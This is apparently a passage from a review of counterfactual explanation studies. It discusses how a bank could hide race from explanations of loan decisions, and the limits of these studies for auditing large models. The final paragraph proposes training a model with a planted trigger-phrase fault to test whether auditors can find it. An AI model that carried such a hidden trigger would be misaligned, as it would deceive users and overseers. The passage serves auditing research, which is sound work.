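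The explanation may not include every cause. The search finds the nearest changes that would reverse the decision, so it may leave out a field that would do so only at a more extreme value. Suppose Alex, a loan applicant, suspects that a bank refused him because of his race. A dishonest bank could define distance so that a change of race always counts as larger than a change of income or debt. As long as some other change would get him the loan, race would never appear in his explanation, even if changing it alone would also reverse the decision. Alex can't tell whether the bank tested a change of race and still got a refusal, or never tested one. To judge whether he has grounds for a complaint, he needs to know which changes the bank tested.

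One remedy is to give applicants two lists. The first would contain every field that can reverse the decision, alone or in combination, with a guarantee that there are no others. The second would contain changes the applicant could realistically make. Alex could use the first to contest the decision and the second to reapply. A searchable database would make a long first list easier to use, but somebody would still have to test all the combinations. A version that requires less testing would cover only the fields the bank is not allowed to use and report every result, including those where the decision stayed the same.

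The experiments described here didn't test whether such a list would help people win complaints. Upadhyay and colleagues deliberately left out challenges to the decision itself, and neither Warren and colleagues nor VanNostrand and colleagues included an appeal in their tasks.

### Reviewers of large models

These experiments also differ greatly from reviewing a large model. SafeLimit has five inputs, and the loan and internship models have four each. The participants were mostly members of the public, although Hoque and Mueller had three machine-learning researchers try their tool. Nobody in these studies reviewed a language model. The explanations concerned individual decisions, while an auditor often works with rates.

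Evidence is therefore missing for the main uses of what-if analysis on large models. Suppose an auditor learns that a sentence in a prompt raises an agent's violation rate by 20 percentage points. These experiments can't show whether knowing this will help her predict the agent's behaviour on other prompts, or whether activation patching results help anybody find a fault. Professional auditors know more than the volunteers did and can run further tests, but they have far more to read, and they too may trust a system too much once they have an explanation.

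Researchers could directly test whether what-if analysis helps auditors find faults in a model. They would train a model with a known fault, such as breaking a rule whenever a certain phrase appears, and give two groups of auditors the same amount of time to find it. One group would get what-if results, and the other would get transcripts from an equal number of ordinary runs. The researchers would need to count false alarms as well as correct findings, because a convincing explanation could increase both.
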